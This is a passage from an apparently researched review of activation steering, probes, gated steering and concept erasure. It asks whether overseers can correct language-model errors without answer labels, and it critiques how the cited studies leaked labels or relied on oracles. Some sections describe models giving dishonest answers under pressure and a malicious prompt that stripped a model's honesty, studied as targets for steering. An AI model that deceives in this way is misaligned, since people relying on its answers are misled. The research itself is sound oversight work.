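| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 | 0% |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 | −200% |

Concept steering did no better than editing random concepts. The best fixed value was zero, meaning the model found more of the missed hazards with hazard concepts switched off. This suggests that the edits disturbed the model and changed some replies at random. Almost all of Steerling's concept values were already close to zero, and the selected concepts averaged 0.053 for detected hazards and 0.051 for missed ones.

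Strong vector steering did much better, but it corrected only 19 of the 79 missed hazards. If it had no net effect, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 4 would occur about 0.3% of the time.

### Where the labels enter the triage study

The 69% and 79% are the figures for an overseer who doesn't know which hazards the model has missed. But the calculation still includes only hazards, and an overseer who knew that could flag all 144 cases without consulting the model. Basu and colleagues report how steering affected the hazards, but not how it affected their 256 harmless cases.

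The missing cases matter because the researchers built the direction only from hazards, so the "detected" group is the group for which the model recommended urgent action. Adding the direction may therefore make urgent advice more likely for everyone, much as the "contradiction" direction described earlier pushed a model towards one label. However, the direction is partly similar to the one that separates hazards from harmless cases. Their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.50.

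Qwen had correctly reassured 216 of the harmless cases. If strong steering turned more than 15 of these (7%) into false alarms, it would lower overall accuracy unless it also removed some existing false alarms. The limit is much lower for the real patient messages. Qwen missed nine hazards there, so at the reported rates steering would catch about two more, and two or three new false alarms among the 170 correct reassurances would cancel that gain. A clinic might accept many false alarms to catch one emergency, but it would need to know how many to expect.

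Concept steering used even more oracle information. For each case, the researchers chose concepts associated with that case's true hazard category, such as anaphylaxis. They excluded the case itself when calculating the associations, so its activations could not influence the choice, but they still had to look up its category. An overseer who already knew that a message described anaphylaxis would not need a correction. The method failed even with this help, which makes the negative result convincing.

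The oracle information makes the success of patching and vector steering less certain. The directions came from the same 65 detected and 79 missed hazards used as the test, so each missed hazard helped define the direction meant to correct it. The study describes no separate test cases. The researchers also tried five strengths and highlighted the best, which was the highest. They compared vector steering with a random direction at similar force only at strength 5, where vector steering gained 10 cases and the random direction lost 6. That supports the view that the direction matters, but the computing budget ran out before they could run the control at strength 10. An overseer could avoid reusing the test cases by building the direction and choosing the strength on old cases.

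About half the errors that steering was meant to correct may have been acceptable replies whose wording the keyword search didn't recognize. The prompt presented the messages as coming from a care coordinator, so Qwen often wrote "contact the patient's healthcare provider" instead of "call your doctor", and the search counted such replies as missed hazards. With a refined search, Qwen's baseline detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, and the number of missed hazards fell from 79 to 39.

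Basu and colleagues argue that the wording problem affects steered and unsteered replies equally. But the steering direction came from comparing replies that contained the keywords with replies that did not. Steering may therefore partly push the model towards the expected wording, so some of the 19 corrections may only be rephrasings.

Some replies may also have changed for reasons unrelated to steering. Qwen's baseline replies came from random sampling, while its steered replies always used the most likely next word. If the counts of 65 and 79 come from the sampled replies, as the matching totals suggest, some replies would have changed even without steering. That would fit the equal numbers of corrections and disruptions at strength 1, even for a random direction.

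By contrast, the sparse autoencoder result is suspicious because the edit changed no replies. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for it. But the procedure also replaced the activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which would normally change at least a few replies, and editing random features had no effect either. A fault in the code could produce the same result. In similar experiments for *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) had to avoid a software setting that made their access to a model's activations fail without warning.

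### What the 98.2% probe score shows

Basu and colleagues contrast these results with a probe on Qwen's activations that scored 98.2%. They subtract the model's 45% detection rate from the probe's score and call the difference of 53 percentage points a "knowledge-action gap". The two numbers are on different scales. The 98.2% is an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hazard gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. Unlike a detection rate, it doesn't depend on the threshold for raising an alarm.

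Comparing accuracy is fairer. The probe classified 96% of all cases correctly, and Qwen's replies were correct in 70%, a gap of 26 points. Using the refined keyword search also cuts the gap, as Basu and colleagues calculate it, roughly in half to 25 points.

Part of the probe's success may come from detecting who wrote the message. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. Labelling every physician-written case a hazard and every patient message harmless would be right 80% of the time, more often than Qwen, with an AUROC of 0.83. The probe could distinguish the two sources by style or length, without any medical knowledge.

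Consistent with this suspicion, the probe already scored 0.96 at layer 0, the earliest tested, before the model had done most of its processing. Words such as "overdose" could also explain a high early score, so this doesn't prove that the probe relied on the source. Training and testing the probe on the physician's cases alone could settle the question, but Basu and colleagues report scores only for the two sources combined.

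### Why a readable signal may not steer

A probe can detect the right property and still give a poor direction for steering. Suppose a model has two activations. Both are 5 for questions about sport and 1 for questions about history, and a true answer adds 1 to the first. The first activation alone is a poor guide to truth because the topic changes it far more than truth does. Subtracting the second from the first removes the topic's effect and leaves 1 for true answers and 0 for false ones, so the best probe has the direction (1, −1). But true and false answers differ on average only by (1, 0), so steering along the probe's direction also lowers the second activation, which is unrelated to truth.

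*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) measured this effect in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, comparing directions at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. Steering with the best probe for truthfulness changed the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as steering with the difference between the averages. For positive and negative sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference. Li and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern on TruthfulQA, where the probe's direction reached 34.8% and the difference between averages reached 42.3%.

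Researchers can also restrict a probe to directions that strongly affect later layers. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), this restriction substantially improved steering while lowering the probe's median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes had been using information with little influence on what the model does next.

Steering with the difference between averages does not always work. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, with questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe separated invented names from real ones perfectly, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Adding the difference between the averages for invented and real names made the model refuse less often.

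The researchers built a second detection direction from the model's output weights by comparing words that open cautious answers, such as "Unfortunately", with words that open confident ones. It was nearly perpendicular (cosine 0.12) to a direction built the same way from refusal words. The model's next word depended mostly on something other than the detection signal. For the Norlandia question, the model gave a 99% probability to "Nor", the start of the invented name, and removing the signal hardly changed this.

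Steering along a direction 15° from the detection direction, towards refusal, worked better. On 60 new questions about invented things, refusals rose from 16 to 40. On 55 questions about real things, the model gave 51 right answers before steering and 50 after. If refusals count as right responses to questions about invented things, steering corrected 55% of fabrications and spoiled 2% of right answers. An overseer could steer the model on every question and get more right responses overall as long as fabrications made up more than about 3.5% of the answers, although this threshold is based on a single spoiled answer.

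It is unclear whether the 15° turn was responsible. In the small test used to choose the angle, the model refused 18 of 20 invented names with the turn and 17 without it. The larger test compared the turned direction with no steering, but not with the unturned direction.

The angle between the detection and refusal directions doesn't predict whether steering will work either. It was similar in four models, but one of them, Llama 3.2-1B, already refused every invented name. On every query, steering also stopped Gemma from wrapping data in formatting marks, even though the steering direction was nearly perpendicular to the average difference between wrapped and unwrapped outputs. This case differed in that the steering direction could itself distinguish the two formats, whereas the refusal direction was a weak detector of invented names.

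### When "wrong" covers many different mistakes

Right answers have little in common with one another, whereas a refusal is the same kind of response whatever the question. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in diffusion models that write code. These models start with blanks and fill them in over several rounds, so an error could be detected while the program can still change. In all six models, probes distinguished programs that passed their tests from programs that failed. The probes also detected single small mistakes, such as `<=` in place of `<`, better than chance.

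The researchers then steered one of the models, DiffuCoder-7B, on 30 programming tasks.

| Edit applied throughout the program | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| Towards passing | 14 |
| Towards failing | 5 |
| Random direction | 15 |
| Random direction, reversed | 14 |

The push towards failing shows that the direction affects the output, but making a program worse is easier than repairing it. One program may need a different loop condition and another an extra line, and Miglani and colleagues suggest that a pass/fail verdict is too coarse to identify either fix. When the push was restricted to the remaining blanks, the model solved 15 tasks, the same as with no steering. It solved only 5 with a direction trained to make correct reference programs more likely.

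A much smaller model shows the same pattern. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a model with three million parameters on puzzles that involve combining six numbers to reach a target. At the end of the model's working, a probe could predict whether the answer was right with an AUROC of about 0.94. On 256 test puzzles, steering with the difference between averages corrected five wrong answers but made four right answers wrong. A direction trained to produce right answers corrected five and made three wrong, and a probe's direction applied to all 22 attention heads corrected three and made seven wrong.

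Here the researchers controlled all the training data and knew exactly which steps could still lead to a solution, so bad labels can't explain the failure. A signal that the current path is wrong could still help the model turn back, but it doesn't identify the sum that would reach the target. Larger models may have more helpful directions, since Nwadike and colleagues cite studies in which steering a model's habits, such as backtracking, improved accuracy.

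In several other experiments, researchers could also read a signal inside the model but could not correct its answers by steering with that signal. Roy and colleagues steered seven models at six strengths and corrected none of their wrong trivia answers, though they steered at only one layer and one position. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports the same gap between reading the signal and correcting answers for medical questions.

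A fixed push might help on some questions and harm on others, so *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) also tested a version that chose the sign of the push from the true answer, which the paper calls "an oracle no deployed detector could have". For one of the two possible true answers, neither sign had any effect at small strengths. With only two possible answers, such a rule would be circular even if it worked, because knowing which sign to use would mean already knowing the answer.

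### Where steering does improve truthfulness

Steering has also improved TruthfulQA results on a somewhat newer model, Llama-3-8B. A method in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) raised the model's combined score by about 17% while keeping more than 96% of answers informative, so the gain did not come from declining to answer. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) also reports gains on Llama-3-8B, but it used only 81 questions for both building and testing the directions.

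Steering may work better on TruthfulQA than on code or arithmetic. TruthfulQA's false answers are mostly popular misconceptions, so the same steering away from them can help on many questions, and a cautious answer often counts as truthful. Sadeghi and Becker tested a harder case, obscure facts that the model may never have learned. They steered the model towards "unknown" and sorted its errors by how often it repeated the same wrong answer when asked again.

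| Effect of steering | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in "I don't know" on uncertain errors | 44 points | 30 points | 18 points |
| Rise on confident errors | 5 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| Rise on questions first answered correctly | 7 points | 3 points | 1 point |
| Errors corrected when a repeat attempt had given the right answer | 11% | 3% | 3% |
| Same, with a random direction | 6% | 6% | 9% |

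Steering replaced many wrong answers with "I don't know", but it produced the right answer about as rarely as a push in a random direction did. In Gemma, it turned about 59 uncertain errors into "I don't know" and lost five right answers. This is useful to an overseer who can look up the missing facts. Most of the confident errors, which the overseer is less likely to suspect, remained. Steering only the questions that a probe flags can reduce this loss, but it requires a gate that turns steering on for those questions.

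Steering helped the largest models in these experiments when the problem was dishonesty. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, tests whether a model under pressure to say something false contradicts the answer it gave when asked neutrally. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) spread the steering over many layers and improved honesty in all seven models tested. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 20.8% to 38.0%. Steering at a single layer instead made two Qwen models less honest. The paper tuned the method on a quarter of the benchmark and included that quarter in its averages, so the gains may be slightly too high.

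In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B, which is about ten times the size of the models in the triage study. They built an honesty direction from 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake and either admitted or hid it. Steering along this direction also significantly raised honesty on MASK, a benchmark that wasn't used to build it. They also used steering to restore much of the honesty that a malicious prompt had removed from Qwen3.6-27B, a more recent model. Methods that steered only when the activations looked dishonest damaged other abilities less than constant steering did.

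Size alone doesn't explain these successes, since Galeone and colleagues found that a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model resisted an edit that worked on the 2-billion-parameter one. The task is also easier because a model that contradicts its own neutral answer has already produced the answer it needs, so steering only has to stop it from giving a different one. An overseer can benefit from this without knowing the right answer, but if the neutral answer is wrong, a model steered to be honest will repeat the mistake.

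## Replacing true answers with a learned rule for when and where to steer

An experimenter who knows the right answers can steer the model only on questions it gets wrong, or pick the layer that works for each question. Several methods aim for the same benefit without knowing the answers to new questions. Their designers use labels from past cases once, to train a rule for when or where to steer, and then apply it using only the new prompt or the model's activations.

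A learned rule can decide whether to steer, how strongly or at which layers to steer, and which answer to steer towards. Deciding whether to steer may take very little knowledge. For example, recognising that a prompt is a maths problem is enough to rule out steering designed for trivia questions. Deciding which answer to steer towards takes much more knowledge, because the rule needs its own answer to each new question.

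### Gates that respond to the topic

Adding a refusal direction to every prompt makes a model refuse harmless requests too. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a gate to prevent this. They found a direction that separates the model's activations on 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts from those on as many harmless ones. For a new prompt, the gate measures how closely the activations line up with this direction and adds the refusal direction only if the result falls on the harmful side of a threshold. They used the labelled prompts to choose the threshold and the layer where the gate reads the activations.

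They then tested the gate on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

When the task is to refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, gated steering raises accuracy as long as harmful prompts make up more than about 2% to 5% of the total, depending on the model. The gate works well here because the type of prompt determines the right response, whereas the topic of a factual question isn't enough to predict whether the model is about to make a mistake.

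Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested gates on steering for truthfulness in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*. They built their steering directions from TruthfulQA and measured the side effects on school arithmetic problems and multiple-choice exam questions. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. COBRAS, their own steering method, recalculates the direction for each activation to move that activation towards nearby ones from true answers and away from nearby ones from false answers.

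| Steering | Truthfulness score | Arithmetic accuracy | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 48.7% | 61.6% |
| Difference between averages | 61.0% | 15.8% | 59.8% |
| Same, with nearest-neighbour gate | 58.6% | 48.9% | 61.6% |
| COBRAS, no gate | 68.1% | 1.3% | 48.5% |
| COBRAS with nearest-neighbour gate | 63.6% | 47.7% | 61.6% |
| COBRAS with its own gate | 64.8% | 48.6% | 61.6% |

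The nearest-neighbour gate stores the activations of false answers from TruthfulQA. For each new prompt, it compares the distance to the 32nd-closest stored example with a reference distance. Steering runs at half strength when the two distances are equal. It drops to 12% of full strength when the example is 1% further away than the reference distance, and to 2% when it is 2% further away, so the gate is close to an on/off switch.

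If half of an overseer's questions resemble TruthfulQA and half are arithmetic, plain steering lowers the average of the two scores by about 7 points, while gated steering raises it by about 8. But the gate takes its reading at the end of the prompt, before the model answers, and compares it only with examples from one set of questions. This means it detects whether a question resembles TruthfulQA and doesn't predict whether the model will get it wrong.

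Within that topic, such a gate can do little to protect right answers. If it lets through the same share of right and wrong outputs (t = f in the formula for flagged outputs), the net gain is t times the gain from steering everything. If steering does more harm than good on these questions, the gate only reduces the loss.

The problem appears on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine. Dalili and colleagues used the same instructions for these questions as for TruthfulQA, and at one setting COBRAS's own gate kept 50% of the steering strength on them, compared with 7% on arithmetic. With a looser setting, the truthfulness score reached 66.3%, but accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 67.1% to 60.3%. Dalili and colleagues acknowledge that the gate may have been detecting the prompt's format as well as its subject, because the arithmetic and exam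 prompts also contained five worked examples each.

The nearest-neighbour gate is also sensitive to its reference distance, which the researchers set at the 98th percentile of the distances among the stored examples. Raising it to the 99.5th percentile increased COBRAS's truthfulness score from 65.5% to 69.2% but cut arithmetic accuracy from 47.5% to 11.6%. On Mistral-7B, the higher setting did not harm arithmetic, and the lower one lost most of the truthfulness gain, scoring 42.7% compared with 59.5% at the higher setting. An overseer would therefore have to tune the gate for each model, using labelled examples of the tasks that steering must not damage.

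### Steering by estimated error

A rule can also use a prediction of the model's error. In *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025) train a probe to estimate how little probability a model gives to the right answer. Their method, MERA, leaves the activations alone if the estimated error is below a threshold. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change that brings the estimate down to the threshold.

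Suppose the probe has weights w = (0.3, 0.4) and the activations are h = (1, 1). The estimated error is 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. With a threshold of 0.2, MERA subtracts twice the weights, giving (0.4, 0.2), which lowers the estimate to 0.2. Activations of (0.2, 0.1) have an estimated error of 0.1, so MERA doesn't change them. The rule therefore determines both whether MERA steers and how strongly. MERA uses one fixed direction for each layer and task, so it doesn't choose an answer for each question.

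The estimate may fall without the answer getting better. To guard against this, the researchers try ten thresholds on a separate set of up to 250 labelled cases. They keep the best threshold only if it raises accuracy by more than a safety margin, and otherwise they don't steer on that task. With N cases, K thresholds and an accepted risk δ of being misled by chance, the margin is √(ln(2K/δ)/(2N)). For 250 cases, ten thresholds and a risk of 1%, it is about 12 percentage points. Lowering the margin to 5 points would take about 1,500 cases. An overseer can run this check without labels for new cases, but the guarantee covers only new cases that resemble the labelled ones.

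Some experiments may have used a looser margin. One Gemma model started at 90% on judging sentiment and improved to about 92%, so it could hardly have gained 12 points on similar calibration cases.

MERA produced some very large gains, but many of the unsteered models did worse than guessing. The table shows some of the largest gains, measured by reading each model's answer directly after the prompt. The last column is the accuracy of always giving the most common label in the data.

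| Task | Model | Unsteered | With MERA | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.6% | 68% | 67.5% |
| Yes/no questions | Gemma-2-2B | 45.2% | 68% | 67.5% |
| Yes/no questions | Qwen-2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 32.8% | 68% | 67.5% |
| Spam detection | Llama-3.2-1B | 12.8% | 89% | 86.4% |
| Spam detection | Qwen-2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 10.8% | 89% | 86.4% |
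| Sentiment | Qwen-2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 7.2% | 72% | 55.3% |
| High-school exams | Llama-3.2-1B, instruction-tuned | 19.5% | 46% | 30.7% |

On the yes/no questions, three very different models ended up with almost the same accuracy, which is also the accuracy of always answering "no". The spam results are similar. In these cases, steering may only have moved the models from favouring the rarer label to favouring the more common one, like the "contradiction" direction described earlier. An overseer who knew how common each label was could do as well without a probe. This can't explain the sentiment and high-school results, so the method sometimes does more than shift models toward the more common label.

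On professional-level exam questions, MERA left five of the six models unchanged. The sixth model's accuracy rose from 20% to 28%, where guessing would give 25%. Not steering is the right decision if no threshold helps, and the overseer loses nothing by it, but the errors remain.

*Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) applies a similar rule while a model works through a problem. The method uses past correct and incorrect solutions to learn how the outputs of certain attention heads drift when the model makes an error, and it corrects those outputs once the drift passes a threshold. The paper reports better results than with no steering or with a fixed push.

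### Choosing layers for each input

The best place to steer a model can differ from one input to the next. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) measured the gain from using the true answers to choose where to steer for each input. They then trained a substitute that makes this choice without the answers.

The test uses six persona traits, such as Christian belief and a desire to create allies. A model answers yes or no to statements such as "I hate helping others", and the desired answer is the one that fits the trait. Both models tested have 32 layers, which gives 4,960 possible sets of three layers. For each statement, the oracle (the "best layer per example" procedure described earlier) steers with every set and keeps the one that most increases the probability of the desired answer. Steering in the same direction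 can make the desired answer more likely at one layer and less likely at another, so choosing layers by their effect on that probability partly amounts to choosing the answer.

Steering at each layer separately and choosing the three with the largest effects worked almost as well as trying every set, because neighbouring layers have similar directions and can replace one another. Nelwan and Wicaksono therefore trained a small network to predict the ranking of layers from the text of the prompt. They used labels to measure the effects on past prompts, but the network can rank layers for a new prompt without them.

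The method also uses a classifier to predict from the prompt whether the desired answer is yes or no. A gate then steers at the top-ranked layer and adds further layers one at a time in rank order, checking after each whether the predicted answer has become more likely. It stops when the improvement levels off or the model no longer gives a clear yes or no. On average it steers at 2.6 layers in Llama-3-8B and 1.8 in Aya-Expanse-8B.

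With three predicted layers per prompt, the method recovered an average of 93% of the oracle's gain on Llama and 65% on Aya across the six traits. On Aya, the results for individual traits ranged from 23% to 92%. These percentages cover only statements where the model initially gave the desired answer a probability below 99%, since the others have almost no room to improve. This left only eight test statements for one trait on Aya. Over all statements, the average probability of the desired answer rose from about 78% to 94% on Llama and from 87% to 90% on Aya.

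The 93% and 65% come from always steering at three layers, without the gate. The gate mainly protected the quality of the text. Across all the tests, it reduced the number of replies that collapsed into nonsense from five to three and slightly increased the average gain. Using one set of layers for every statement was much riskier, even when the researchers chose the set with the answer key. At five layers, it changed 228 answers from undesired to desired and 249 from desired to undesired.

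These results provide little evidence about correcting facts, because the "right" answer here is the one that matches a trait the experimenter chose. To predict it, the classifier only has to detect whether a statement expresses or contradicts the trait. Someone with no information about the model can see that a person who wants allies would say no to "I hate helping others". Making the same prediction for "Does this drug interact with warfarin?" would require the medical answer.

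The classifier also makes steering unnecessary if the overseer only wants a yes-or-no answer. It predicted the desired answer for 96% of the statements on Llama and 97% on Aya. After steering, the models gave that answer average probabilities of 94% and 90%. An average probability isn't quite the same as a share of right answers, but using the classifier's answer directly would probably have done at least as well. Steering could still be useful for changing how a model behaves in longer conversations, but the study didn't test this. The researchers also trained the method separately for each trait and model, and didn't test whether it works on new ones without retraining.

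Even the oracle does not correct every answer. Of 206 statements where the model strongly favoured the undesired answer, the model kept that answer for 155 under every method of choosing layers, including the full search.

### Moving a model towards a probe's answer

On factual multiple-choice questions, a rule for choosing the steering direction has to predict the right option. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, train a knowledge probe to predict which option is right and a prediction probe, on the same activations, to predict which option the model will choose. Their method, KAPPA, applies the smallest change to the activations that makes the prediction probe's scores match the knowledge probe's.

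Suppose a question has options A and B, and a positive score means A. The prediction probe reads the first activation and the knowledge probe reads the second. If the activations are (−1, 2), the model is about to choose B, but the knowledge probe's score indicates A. KAPPA replaces the first value with the second, giving (2, 2), and the later layers should now produce A. In a real model, each probe reads thousands of activations and produces a score for every option. If W holds the prediction probe's weights, KAPPA subtracts the prediction scores from the knowledge scores, multiplies the result by W(WᵀW)⁻¹, and adds it to the activations.

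The size and direction of the push therefore depend on the question, and nobody has to supply its answer. But the knowledge probe's highest-scoring option is already an answer, so the table compares KAPPA, applied at six layers, with using that option directly.

| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B: unsteered | KAPPA | Probe alone | Llama 3.1 8B: unsteered | KAPPA | Probe alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
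| School mathematics | 47.8% | 49.2% | 50.3% | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Logic puzzles | 51.0% | 53.6% | 55.4% | 45.1% | 50.1% | 50.7% |
| Language puzzles | 61.1% | 63.6% | 66.2% | 59.6% | 60.2% | 63.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 64.1% | 80.1% | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| Age bias | 83.2% | 85.5% | 92.5% | 59.9% | 76.8% | 89.1% |
| Religious bias | 79.6% | 80.5% | 80.3% | 67.6% | 68.8% | 78.1% |

KAPPA improves on the unsteered model in every row, but it beats the knowledge probe alone only once, by 0.2 points. On TruthfulQA with Qwen, its gain is a quarter of the probe's. In further tests with one and three layers, KAPPA did not beat the probe on any benchmark. An overseer with multiple-choice questions and enough labelled examples to train the probes would therefore do better to use the knowledge probe's answers than to steer the model.

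The probe may have succeeded without the model having worked out each answer. In the bias questions, "undetermined" is the right option about half the time. Llama chose it for 13–27% of them, and the knowledge probe for 38–51%. The probe may have learned partly from the labels that this option is often right. An overseer could also tell the model this in the prompt.

The probe added little on questions that depend on specific facts. Its accuracy ranged from 0.6 points below the model's own to 0.2 points above it on exam questions in science and social science, a separate set of school science questions, and questions about medical research. KAPPA would therefore give almost no help on such questions to an overseer who hopes to correct gaps in a model's knowledge.

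The probes sometimes work on tasks other than the one that supplied their labels. Probes trained on TruthfulQA labels increased the model's agreement with the knowledge probe by 5.7 points on the age-bias questions, and probes trained on language-puzzle labels increased it by 4.8 points on school mathematics. Most other combinations transferred poorly. Agreement is how often the model's answer matches the knowledge probe's, so these figures don't measure gains in accuracy.

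KAPPA has a clearer advantage over reading out the probe when there are no options to choose from. Park and colleagues removed the options, applied the edit to every word of Qwen's reply, and had another language model mark the answers. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA, stayed almost the same on the age-bias questions (89.7% to 89.9%), and fell from 91.6% to 90.7% on school mathematics. When the unsteered model had to pick an option immediately on the mathematics problems, it scored 47.8%, and KAPPA added 1.4 points. Letting the model write out its answer corrected many more of these errors than steering did, and it needed no labels.

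## Removing or rewriting a concept when no case-by-case answers exist

Suppose a model guesses people's professions from their biographies, and an overseer knows that gender should not affect the guesses. The overseer can remove the concept of gender from the model's processing of every biography without looking up anyone's profession. The gates and probes in the last section needed training on past cases with known answers. Removing a concept can work even when all the available labels fit the wrong rule as well as the right one.

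### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested this idea with a method called SHIFT. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses. A classifier that sorts these people by gender gets every profession right, so no score on this data can reveal which of the two it has learned. Erasure methods such as *LEACE* don't help here, because the gender labels and the profession labels are identical, and erasing one would erase the other. SHIFT instead relies on a person's judgement:

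1. Train a simple classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model.
2. Split the activations into features with sparse autoencoders, and estimate how strongly each feature affects the classifier. This gave 67 influential features.
3. Look at the texts that activate each feature most and the words it makes more likely, then decide whether it is relevant to profession. The researchers rejected 55 features, including one that responds to female-related words and promotes "husband" and "née". They kept one that responds to "RN" and "nurse".
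4. Set the rejected features to zero for every biography.
5. If desired, retrain the classifier on the original training set with those features still removed.

The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The oracle in the table is a classifier trained on labelled biographies from all four groups. The two middle columns are calculated from the reported accuracies for profession and gender, since a correct guess about a female professor's profession counts as an incorrect guess about her gender.

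| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Male professors, female nurses | Female professors, male nurses | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 99.3% | 24.5% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 92.5% | 84.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1% | 95.1% | 91.1% | 89.0% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 92.4% | 93.6% | 91.9% |

SHIFT alone achieved 86% of the gain that the missing labels would have provided, and SHIFT with retraining achieved all of it. For the worst group, the figures were 76% and 96%.

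The edit lowers accuracy for people who fit the pattern, because gender helped the model classify them correctly. It raises overall accuracy only if female professors and male nurses make up more than about 10% of new cases, or 6% with retraining. An overseer whose labelled biographies all fit the pattern would see accuracy fall from about 99% to 93% and might conclude that the edit had failed. They would have to trust their judgement that the model should not base its answer on gender, a view they might also hold for reasons of fairness.

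### What the judges already knew

Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method that works even if nobody knows the unwanted signal in advance, because the judge considers each feature separately. Their experiment was easier because the researchers judged the features themselves, after building a dataset in which gender was the shortcut. Features that respond to "he" or to women's names are also easy to recognise, whereas an overseer might not recognise a less familiar shortcut, such as the house style of one website. Knowing the shortcut did not tell the researchers anyone's profession, so the result still avoids the circularity.

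Labels for individual people had little influence on the settings. The researchers interpreted the features using texts from a general, unlabeled collection, and they tuned the original and oracle classifiers but not SHIFT. When deciding which layer to read and how to average over words, they looked at the accuracy of the oracle, which uses the missing labels. But all the classifiers shared those choices, so SHIFT gained no obvious advantage from them.

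Using labels to choose the features worked no better than human judgement. Removing the 55 features that most affected gender predictions on the balanced test set gave the same overall accuracy, 88.5%, but accuracy for the worst group was 62.9%, compared with 76.0% for human judgement. A feature that strongly affects gender predictions may also carry information about profession, which a person can take into account.

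The features had to be understandable for this to work. Raters scored the influential features 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability on average, compared with 36.0 for the model's individual neurons. The researchers gave up on having people choose neurons. Even using the labels to choose 55 neurons raised accuracy only to 75.5%.

An overseer can also choose the concepts a classifier should use. The researchers listed 20 relevant words, such as "hospital" and "dissertation", and trained a classifier whose only inputs were how closely each biography matched them. It reached 83.3%, or 69% of the oracle's gain, without anyone inspecting features. The researchers chose one detail of this method because it improved performance, so if they measured that improvement on the balanced set, 83.3% is slightly too high.

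### Benchmark versions of SHIFT

Several later studies use SHIFT to compare sparse autoencoders. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the general-purpose autoencoders with ones specialised for rarer concepts. This raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 76.0% to 88.5% when measured before retraining, but only from 89.0% to 89.5% when measured after it.

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) automated the test by replacing the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After they adjusted its instructions using 60 features they had labelled by hand, its agreement with their labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They score an autoencoder by dividing the gain in accuracy from removing features by the gain from training on the intended label.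 This is the same measure as the retained fraction.

Their second version replaces the judge with a probe trained to predict gender, and removes the features that affect the probe most. This is faster, but it requires information that SHIFT was designed to do without. Gender and profession always match in the training set, so a probe can isolate gender only with data in which they differ. An overseer might still find such data, such as biographies of chefs and lawyers whose gender is known, more easily than the missing profession labels. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also uses a probe for the unwanted signal to choose features, and *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes the benchmark in similar terms. High scores on these tests therefore show that an autoencoder separates gender from profession, but not that an overseer would find the right features unaided.

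For the *SAEBench* benchmark, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 autoencoders and usually removed 20 features at a time. Most designs removed the unwanted signal less well as the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, and removing more features did not reverse the pattern. The researchers suspect that larger autoencoders split a broad concept into many narrow ones. A small autoencoder might have one feature for all female pronouns and names, while a large one might spread them over dozens of features, and a judge would have to find them all. One design, Matryoshka, learns broad and narrow features together and generally improved with size, but it showed no such advantage on a much smaller language model.

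### People removing misleading concepts

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) tested the judgement of people who did not know the shortcut. They turned trained image classifiers into bottleneck models by measuring how strongly each image's activations matched each concept in a list, then fitting a weight from every concept to every class. Setting one weight to zero changes the model's behaviour on all images, unlike the single-case corrections described earlier.

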